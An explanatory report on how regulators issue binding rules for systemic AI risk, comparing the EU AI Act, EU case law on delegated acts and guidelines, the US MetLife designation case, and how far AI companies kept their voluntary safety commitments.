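# Binding rules for systemic AI risk: how regulators issue them and how they compare with voluntary standards

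## Systemic risk and the kinds of rule a regulator can issue

Systemic risk is risk that can spread widely through a market or a society, beyond the company where it starts. The term comes from finance, where the crisis of 2008 made it a central concern of regulators. European Union (EU) law has since extended it to large online platforms and, in 2024, to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. To reduce such a risk, a regulator can use binding rules, which companies must follow or face a penalty. It can also rely on voluntary standards, which companies follow because they see some advantage in them.

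When an AI model poses a systemic risk, *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission had only a voluntary standard to rely on, the provider could decline the request and carry on as before.

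### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic risk" means different things in different laws. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare the main legal uses, starting with finance. In finance, the concept grew partly out of research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off failures elsewhere. One much-cited definition describes systemic risk as the risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to its parts. The EU wrote a similar idea into law in 2010, when it created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system as a whole. The Board's founding regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. On this view, a bank's connections matter more than its conduct, so a badly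 run bank that no other institution depends on is a problem for its customers and owners but probably not for the system.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, contains no definition at all. Its systemic-risk duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce four kinds of harm:

- the spread of illegal content;
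- damage to fundamental rights;
- damage to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors.

A harm can count as systemic without causing a collapse. Reach makes it systemic, much as interconnection does in finance, because a recommendation algorithm can put the same false health claim in front of millions of people within hours. Critics object that an open list lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms determine what counts as systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues accept that the list is loose but still think it captures systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

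The AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes it as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...". A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced such models can do. The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", through either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model to the products that other companies build on it, whereas a harm under the Digital Services Act spreads from user to user.

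The word "specific" in this definition can be read in three ways. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law supports the middle reading, under which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it markedly more likely or more severe. For example, an old model and a new one might both give some help to a person trying to build a biological weapon. If the new one gives far more help, the increase makes the risk systemic. The narrowest reading covers only types of harm that the most advanced models alone can cause. Very little would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The broadest reading, which Hacker and colleagues would prefer, covers risks from anything advanced models can do, such as writing text, so everyday failings like false statements would count too.

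This reading awkwardly excludes from the definition any danger that is equally high in old and new models. Sexualised fake images of real people are one example, because image generators well behind the state of the art can produce them. A model can also drop out of the definition when newer models overtake it, even though its users and its dangers stay the same. Hacker and colleagues grant that lawmakers may have good reasons to put the heaviest duties on a few models, such as sparing small companies or giving everyone a clear line. They object to writing that choice into the definition of the risk, and the objection seems sound. The EU had to deal with the fake images separately, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It bans AI systems that make such images without the subject's consent, if that is their purpose or a foreseeable result that they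 lack reasonable safeguards to prevent.

### Training compute as a rough measure of scale

A definition that depends on "the most advanced" models needs some way of ranking them. The simplest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a calculation on the kind of number that computers use to approximate real numbers. For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb is

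training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the 10²⁵ above which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

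A company can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute measures only what went into a model, and capability can rise without more of it. Hacker and colleagues point out that better training methods have already put the EU's threshold under strain. They add that compute doesn't measure where a model is used. Relying on it is like judging a bank's risk by its size without looking at who has lent to it, since a small model deep inside critical infrastructure may do more damage when it fails than a huge one that few people use.

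### What a regulator can issue, and whom it binds

A text's legal form determines whether a company has to obey it. *Article 288* of one of the European Union's founding treaties sets out the basic types. A regulation binds everyone within its scope and applies directly in every member state. A decision that names its addressees binds only them, and recommendations and opinions bind nobody. Lawmakers can also authorise the Commission to fill in or amend the less essential parts of a law through delegated acts, as the legal database EUR-Lex explains, or to set uniform conditions for applying it through implementing acts. The table shows how these forms, and some looser ones, work under the AI Act. In the table, the AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and an "AI system" is a working application, such as a chatbot, rather than the model underneath.

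| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (in the EU, usually a regulation) | The European Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Every company within its scope | The company breaks the law and risks orders and fines |
| Delegated or implementing act | The Commission, using a power in the statute | Every company within its terms | The same as for the statute, unless the act leaves another way to comply |
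| Individual decision | The Commission, including its AI Office | The company it names | The company risks a fine, which it can contest in court |
| Binding commitment | The company offers the terms and the Commission adopts them by decision | That company | Under the rules for AI systems, the AI Office can reopen the case and fine the company |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody | The company must show in some other way that it complies with the statute |
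| Code of practice | Outside experts, with companies and other groups, in a process that the AI Office runs | Nobody by law, though signatories promise to follow it | The company must show in some other way that it complies with the statute |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No company | Nothing directly, but the company may be breaking the statute as the Commission reads it |

A company is free to ignore both harmonised standards and codes of practice, but the benefits of following them differ. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a product that meets a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard. The authorities must then prove that the product breaks the law, whereas otherwise the company would have to show that it complies. A code of practice carries no such presumption. Hacker and colleagues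 write that companies that sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose models do receive one, but the preamble to the EU's 2026 amendment rules this out and describes the codes as having "limited legal effect".

### Why "binding guidelines" is usually a misnomer

The phrase "binding guidelines" combines two separate rows of the table. Guidelines explain how a regulator interprets an existing duty, and departing from them is not in itself a breach. A company that does so has broken the statute if the regulator's interpretation is correct, but a court can decide in the company's favour if it is wrong.

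Guidelines can still have considerable influence on how lawyers interpret a law, even though they do not change its text. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, lists five sets that the Commission published under the AI Act between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them still a draft. The set of 18 July 2025 covers the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. In it the Commission treats high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues cite this as one reason why the narrower reading of "specific" prevails.

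The European Commission can change the Act's compute threshold by delegated act, as it notes in its answers to general questions about the Act. Lowering the threshold this way would bring more models under the presumption at once, while putting the same number in guidelines would leave the legal threshold unchanged.

Riesenhuber's *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)* explains that EU law classifies an act by its content, not its title, and that this classification determines the act's effect and how a company can challenge it. If the Commission issued "guidelines" that in substance created a new duty, a company could ask whether the Commission had the power to create it. A practical way to test whether a guideline is binding, in the EU or elsewhere, is to look for the statute or formal decision that the penalty comes from.

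### A rule for every company and an order to one

The 2026 ban on systems that make fake intimate images is a general rule. It covers every company that offers such a system in the EU, including companies based elsewhere (see the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and Council did not have to prove anything against a particular company to adopt it, but they did have to agree on a text and take it through the full legislative procedure.

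A regulator can issue an order to one company without new legislation, but it needs evidence about that company. The company also has rights of defence. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The regulator can tailor an order closely to one model, but the order does not bind a competitor whose model has the same weakness until the regulator builds a separate case. A binding commitment also applies only to the company that makes it, although that company drafts the terms itself.

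Whether an order to one company or a general rule suits a risk better depends partly on where the risk arises. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures of a single model from failures that several models share. When hundreds of products rely on one model, an order to its provider can affect all of them. When several companies train their models on similar data and the models fail in the same way at the same time, no single company is the obvious recipient of an order, and correcting one model may achieve little. A general rule seems better suited to that case, although it takes longer to issue.

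### From noticing a risk to enforcing a rule

Whatever instrument a regulator ends up with, it has to get through the same five steps.

1. Notice a risk. The first sign may be an accident, a company's own report or a warning from researchers. Under the AI Act, a panel of scientists can send the Commission a formal alert.
2. Establish the risk with evidence. Before the Commission asks a provider to reduce a systemic risk, its evaluation of the model must have produced "serious and substantiated concern".
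3. Choose an instrument, which includes deciding between a rule for all companies and an order to one.
4. Adopt it lawfully. The regulator needs a legal power that covers the measure, and it has to follow the procedure attached to that power. A company that loses the argument about the risk may still win in court on this point.
5. Enforce it, by checking what companies do and penalising those that do not comply.

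If a regulator chooses a purely voluntary standard at the third step, companies have no duty to comply, so the regulator has nothing to enforce at the fifth. It can publish its evidence and name the companies that don't follow the standard, but the outcome then depends on those companies.

One objection to this sequence is that it starts too late. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study partly funded by Microsoft, examine four regulatory systems, including UK financial services and the AI Act. Under all four, companies are expected to run a similar cycle of their own, identifying risks, adding safeguards, watching for failures and then improving the safeguards. The cycle depends on the company being able to foresee what its technology will do, which is harder with AI agents because they work out for themselves how to reach a goal and then act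 on it. Knowledge of the risks is also scattered, because the developer knows the model's flaws and the business using it knows the setting, and often neither has told the other. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for such systems. If they are right, an order that follows a careful investigation may come after the damage, so duties that apply in advance matter more. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk whether or not the Commission has opened a case.

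## Financial regulation after 2008: what a finding of systemic risk allowed regulators to do

US regulators tried voluntary supervision of systemic risk in finance before Congress gave them binding powers. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, supervised the parent companies of five large investment banks under a programme that the banks could join or leave at will. One of them, Bear Stearns, had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, and another, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt that September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme the same month and blamed its voluntary basis. The voluntary basis was only part of the problem, since the SEC's inspector general found that staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns and not acted on them.

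### A finding from one body and rules from another

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made supervision compulsory. Under the act, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose voting members are mostly the heads of US financial regulators, decides whether a company could threaten the country's financial stability. If it could, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the company and writes stricter rules for it. Large banks face such rules because of their size alone, so the council's decision matters for "nonbanks" such as insurers.

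Section 113 of the Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate a nonbank on either of two grounds, which the council summarises in *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The first is that serious financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability, and the second is that the company's size, connections or mix of activities could. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council.

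Once the council designates a company, Section 165 requires the Federal Reserve to separately set rules for it on capital, borrowing, liquidity (how much the company can quickly turn into cash) and risk management. The Federal Reserve must also require a plan for winding the company up and limit how much it has at stake with any one other company. The council designated GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, in July 2013, but the Federal Reserve did not publish standards for it until July 2015. By then General Electric had announced that it would sell most of the business and ask the council to lift the designation, which the council did in June 2016. The prospect of stricter rules may have influenced the company more than the rules themselves.

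The EU separated identifying a systemic risk from making rules about it even more sharply. Under its founding regulation of 2010, the European Systemic Risk Board can warn of significant risks to the financial system and recommend action, but it addresses its warnings and recommendations to the EU, member states or supervisors, never to banks. Recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". If the Board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers. It can also publish a recommendation to add pressure, but it cannot fine anyone or impose the measure itself.

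This process can be slow. In November 2016 the Board warned eight countries about growing risks in their housing markets. Nearly three years later, in 2019, it sent recommendations to six of them because it judged that their governments and supervisors had not done enough. Any binding limit on mortgage lending still had to come from a national authority under national law.

### MetLife's challenge to its designation

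The main court test of the council's power arose from its designation of MetLife, one of the largest US insurers. The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering designation. Over the following year, council staff met the company's representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. After a hearing, the council voted 9 to 1 on 18 December 2014 to designate MetLife, finding that the company's financial distress could threaten US financial stability.

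The council saw two ways that trouble at MetLife could spread. Firms and investors with money in MetLife could lose it, a route the council called exposure. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would lower the value of similar assets held by others. The council also concluded that existing supervisors could not prevent either outcome, and that the group's complexity would make it hard to wind up.

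Of the four companies that the council had designated (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife), only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016, but she rejected MetLife's claim that its foreign business put it outside section 113. That section covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities, so it gives the council no power over an AI developer whose own business is software, even if every large US bank relied on the developer's model. The council does have a working group on AI, whose work Treasury staff presented in July 2026, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

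The Act let Collyer overturn the designation itself only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which judges normally accept any decision that has a rational explanation. She found that it was, partly because the council had departed from guidance it published in 2012. That guidance sorted six criteria into two groups. A company's size, its connections and how easily others could replace its services would show how far its distress might spread. Its borrowing, its dependence on short-term funding and the supervision it already had would show how vulnerable it was to distress. In MetLife's case the council used all six criteria to judge the effects of distress and did not assess how likely distress was. Collyer accepted that the council could change its method if it admitted the change and gave reasons, but the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed.

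The guidance placed no duty on MetLife, but it still constrained the council that wrote it. Collyer treated the guidance as a formal rule because the council had consulted the public on it. She added that the council would have had to explain departing from it even if it were only an interpretation.

The council had also defined a threat to financial stability as a disruption severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. Collyer wrote that "predictive judgment must be based on reasoned predictions", but the council's analysis added up how much money others had at stake in MetLife without estimating how much they would lose. Investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security, and the council wrote only that they "could sustain losses". MetLife objected that the council had ignored $48.7 billion of collateral, meaning assets that creditors could keep if MetLife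 failed to pay. The council replied that creditors might sell the collateral, and that the danger would then come from falling prices instead of creditors' losses. That is a reasonable point about how crises spread, but the council did not estimate the size of the losses or the fall in prices.

The council's other failing was that it refused on principle to weigh what designation would cost MetLife, because the Dodd-Frank Act did not require it to. But the Act's list of factors ends with any other "risk-related factors" that the council considers appropriate. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about power plants, that an agency cannot decide whether regulation is "appropriate" while ignoring its cost. Collyer treated cost as related to risk because, as MetLife had argued, billions of dollars in new expenses could make the company more fragile. This reasoning is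 debatable, since almost any expense weakens a company a little.

The council had suggested leaving cost until the Federal Reserve wrote its standards for MetLife. Collyer rejected this because the designation was already a decision to regulate. Her answer fits awkwardly with the Act's two stages, since the council now has to weigh the cost of rules that the Federal Reserve has not yet written.

*MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015), filed in support of the council, had taken the opposite view, arguing that Congress had deliberately kept the courts' role small and that the designation easily met the lenient standard. The government appealed, as the National Law Review reported, but in January 2018, under a new administration, the council and MetLife agreed to drop the case, so no higher court settled the matter. The ruling also did not cover the Act's other ground, on size and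 activities, which the council had not invoked. Collyer observed that the council's emphasis on connections would have suited that ground. A regulator that cannot estimate how likely a company is to fail may do better with a ground of that kind, if its law has one.

### How the council's policy has changed since

By October 2018 the council had also released AIG and Prudential Financial, which left no nonbank designated under section 113. It replaced its guidance in 2019 and again in 2023, and in March 2026 it proposed another replacement that mostly returns to the 2019 approach.

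| Question | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the council start? | With risky activities across the market, and with single companies only if that fails | Wherever it sees the risk | As in 2019 |
| Does it weigh costs and benefits before designating? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
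| What counts as a threat? | Disruption that could do severe damage to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | As in 2019 |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links the proposed cost-benefit analysis to both the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling. The 2023 council had left out such an analysis. *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Venable, noted that this omission might come up in future litigation. The 2023 guidance eased the formal requirements for designation, but the council of that period made no designations under it.

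The 2026 proposal goes beyond a return to 2019 in one respect, by having the council treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible source of financial risk. Burdensome regulation could therefore itself count as a danger to stability. Before designating any company, the council would identify what the company or its existing regulators could do to remove the threat. The company could then choose to reduce the risk, knowing that the council might otherwise designate it, a pressure that a purely voluntary standard lacks.

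The council was still working on a final text in July 2026, according to the US Treasury. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes at the September meeting only on the council's budget and the minutes of earlier meetings. The 2023 guidance stands until the council adopts a replacement. Section 113's two grounds for designation have not changed, but a large insurer's chance of being designated has depended heavily on who was running the council.

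### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Financial regulators can at least attempt the kind of estimate that Collyer wanted. They have decades of data on loan defaults, insurance claims and bank failures, nearly all of it measured in money, and companies report their accounts in standard forms. Hacker and colleagues cite research that contrasts the fairly explicit mandates and indicators of financial regulators with the vaguer concepts in EU digital law. Good data gave financial regulators a starting point that AI regulators mostly lack, but it did not prevent the crisis of 2008, partly because many lenders' models relied on years in which US house prices had risen.

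The gap matters most when a regulator has to weigh costs against benefits. In simplified form, the yearly benefit of designating a company is

expected benefit = chance of distress × damage if it happens × share of the damage that the rules prevent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a failure is 1% a year, the damage would be $200 billion and the rules would prevent a tenth of it. The benefit is then 0.01 × $200 billion × 0.1 = $200 million a year. Rules that cost $100 million a year would pass the test, and rules that cost $300 million would fail. For an insurer, the record of past failures limits the range of plausible estimates of that chance. For a disaster that no AI model has yet caused, one expert might say 1% and another 0.01%, which would put the benefit anywhere between $2 million and $200 million a year. With a range that wide, a regulator could justify almost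 any decision and a company could challenge it.

AI regulators have one advantage over financial regulators in that they can test a model repeatedly for a dangerous ability, whereas nobody can make an insurer fail in order to study the effects. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they provide much less evidence of how often someone will use it to cause harm. The AI Act does not require the Commission to forecast losses before it requests mitigation, so a model provider could not simply repeat MetLife's argument before the EU's Court of Justice and would be more likely to dispute the Commission's powers.

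### Who may bind whom in EU law

Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limit the European Commission's power to issue binding rules. Article 290 governs delegated acts, which can add to a law. That law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power, and it can let the Parliament or the Council revoke the power or block an act. Article 291 governs implementing acts, which member states oversee through committees of officials.

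The Court of Justice considered the line between delegated and implementing acts in *Parliament v Commission* (Case C-65/13), decided in 2014. The Commission had used an implementing decision to reorganise EURES, a network through which European employment services share job vacancies. The Parliament argued that the decision added to the underlying regulation and so needed a delegated act. The Court sided with the Commission because the decision only gave detail to what the regulation already provided. But it held that an implementing act may not supplement or amend the underlying law, even on a minor point. The act must follow that law's general aims and be necessary or appropriate for applying it. Under the AI Act, the Commission could therefore use an implementing act to settle the procedure for an existing duty, but not to create a new duty.

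#### Powers handed to other bodies

Lawmakers sometimes want a specialised body to act instead of the Commission. The limits on this go back to *Meroni v High Authority* (Case 9/56), decided in 1958. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, left two private bodies in Brussels to run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested the payment the High Authority demanded from it under the scheme, and the Court annulled the demand. It held that an authority can delegate only powers it has itself, and that these must be clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, not a wide discretion to make policy.

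After 2008 that limit threatened the EU's new financial agencies. A 2012 regulation allowed one of them, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. According to Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA could act when national authorities had not dealt with a threat to financial stability or the orderly working of markets. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the power. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, one of the lawyers who advise the Court before it rules, agreed that the power should be annulled. In the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013), he argued that it went beyond what the EU could adopt as a measure to harmonise the internal market.

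The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power in January 2014 because conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). For instance, ESMA had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board before it acted, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. The United Kingdom had also argued that the treaty let lawmakers give binding powers only through the routes in Articles 290 and 291. The Court disagreed, as the European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains, which left room for lawmakers to give such powers directly to an agency. ESMA used its power in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, when it temporarily set a much lower threshold for reporting short positions.

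*Meroni* probably restrains the AI Office little, because the Office is part of the Commission and not a separate body. *Meroni* would matter if the Commission left a decision to outsiders. Independent experts can test a model for the Commission, but a provider would have a good argument against an order if those experts had in effect decided what the order required.

#### Texts that do not bind but still count

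Regulators issue far more guidelines and recommendations than binding acts, and the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide what legal effect the non-binding ones have. In *Grimaldi* (Case C-322/88, 1989), an Italian who had worked in Belgium wanted a Belgian fund to recognise his hand condition as an occupational disease. Belgium's official list did not include it, so he relied on two Commission recommendations from the 1960s. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable right, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially where they help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules.

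In 2014 the European Commission recommended ways to protect people who gamble online. Belgium regarded the recommendation as a disguised attempt to harmonise national gambling laws and sought to have it annulled. A lower court refused to hear the challenge, and the EU Court of Justice upheld that refusal in 2018 in *Belgium v Commission* (Case C-16/16 P). A direct action for annulment can only challenge acts that are meant to have binding legal effects. The Court judges this from a text's content, its context and the powers of the body that wrote it. The recommendation was not binding on any of these counts.

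The most useful court case for AI guidelines comes from finance. In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA), another of the EU's financial agencies, issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers. The French banking supervisor announced that it complied with them and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation objected, and France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice for a ruling. In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court found that the guidelines were not binding, because the EBA had mostly avoided mandatory wording and national supervisors could depart from the guidelines if they gave reasons. The Court reached this conclusion even though the EBA's founding regulation requires supervisors and banks to "make every effort to comply".

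The federation could therefore not have asked for annulment directly, but the Court examined the guidelines' validity because a national court had asked it to. It applied a strict standard, reasoning that guidelines can lead supervisors to press banks into significant changes, so the EBA may issue them only as far as lawmakers have expressly allowed. Advocate General Michal Bobek had advised the Court to declare the guidelines invalid, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-911/19* (2021). The Court found that the EBA had stayed within its powers. The federation later challenged EBA guidelines again in France, but the French court did not refer that case to the Court of Justice, as Quelhas recounts in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*.

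A company can therefore find it harder to challenge a non-binding text than a binding one, even when its supervisor treats the two in much the same way. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission both writes the guidelines and enforces the Act, with no national supervisor in between. A provider that disagreed with the guidelines would probably have to wait for a decision or a fine and then challenge that decision or fine.

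### Tests for an act by an AI regulator

The first five of these tests come from EU law, and the last two come from the MetLife ruling, which does not bind courts outside the United States.

1. Is the act meant to bind, judging by its content, its context and its author's powers? If so, a company that it directly affects can ask a court to annul it, whatever its title (*Belgium v Commission*).
2. Does a Commission act add to the law or change it? Then the Commission needs a delegated act and a clause in the law that permits one. An implementing act can only set out how to apply duties that already exist (Articles 290 and 291, *Parliament v Commission*).
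3. Has someone other than the Commission made the decision? Then the law must define that body's power closely enough for a court to check how it used it (*Meroni* and the short-selling case).
4. If an agency's text is only guidance, did lawmakers expressly allow it to issue guidance on that subject? A court can still declare the text invalid if they did not (*FBF*).
5. Does a non-binding text explain or supplement a binding rule? National judges then have to take it into consideration, although a company cannot be in breach of the text itself (*Grimaldi*).
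6. Did the regulator follow the method that it had published? If it departed from the method, it needs to have said so and given reasons.
7. Did the regulator show how the harm would come about and how serious it would be, and did it weigh the cost of acting? A list of everyone who depends on the company's product would not be enough.

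## Voluntary commitments by AI companies from 2023 and how far they were kept

The US government had no law like the Dodd-Frank Act for AI when it first addressed the risks of the most capable models, so it asked their developers for promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

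### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the full text of the commitments, mixes firm promises with loose ones. Companies promised to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in major new models (red-teaming), to publish a report on each model's limitations and safety tests, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. More loosely, they committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children, without specifying how much would be enough.

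Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Taken literally, they did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. In the September version, the threshold was instead the company's own most advanced model.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. A company that broke one risked little beyond bad publicity, because the text provides for no inspections or penalties. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

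The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced by the UK and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went further than the White House text. Nine of the 16 signatories had already signed that text. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and xAI from the United States. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the point at which a model's risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below that point. If it could not stay below it, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

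That promise is much stricter than anything in the White House text. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and could change its approach if it published its reasons. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House text sets a penalty for a breach.

### How many promises the companies kept

At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's testers that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

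The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, are not on the list.

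Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

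| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Most companies that make no such models scored automatically; the eight that do make them averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
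| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements to give the US government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
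| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper's abstract has the lower figure; its table has the higher one and gives Palantir full marks |

These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how, perhaps for good security reasons, scores zero. Other marks were too easy to earn. Companies got one for describing a model's capabilities, which is ordinary marketing, and Meta earned the mark for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. Since nobody scored the companies before they signed, the study can't show how much the promises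 changed their conduct.

A company can also make a promise easy to keep by wording it loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall. However, the study graded what companies wrote, and a company well behind the leaders may write ambitious promises because it feels less pressure to carry them out.

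For the latest independent scoring, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish full safety frameworks, more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

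The experts could consider a wider range of evidence than Wang and colleagues did, but they chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights for customers to adapt. A low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, because the experts judged companies by their own idea of good practice. DeepSeek, for instance, signed neither the White House commitments nor the original Seoul commitments.

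### The case for voluntary commitments, and the problem of cost

Governments can obtain promises quickly. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (July 2023) observed that binding rules would take time and that the commitments offered some accountability in the meantime. Binding rules did take time in the EU, where the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

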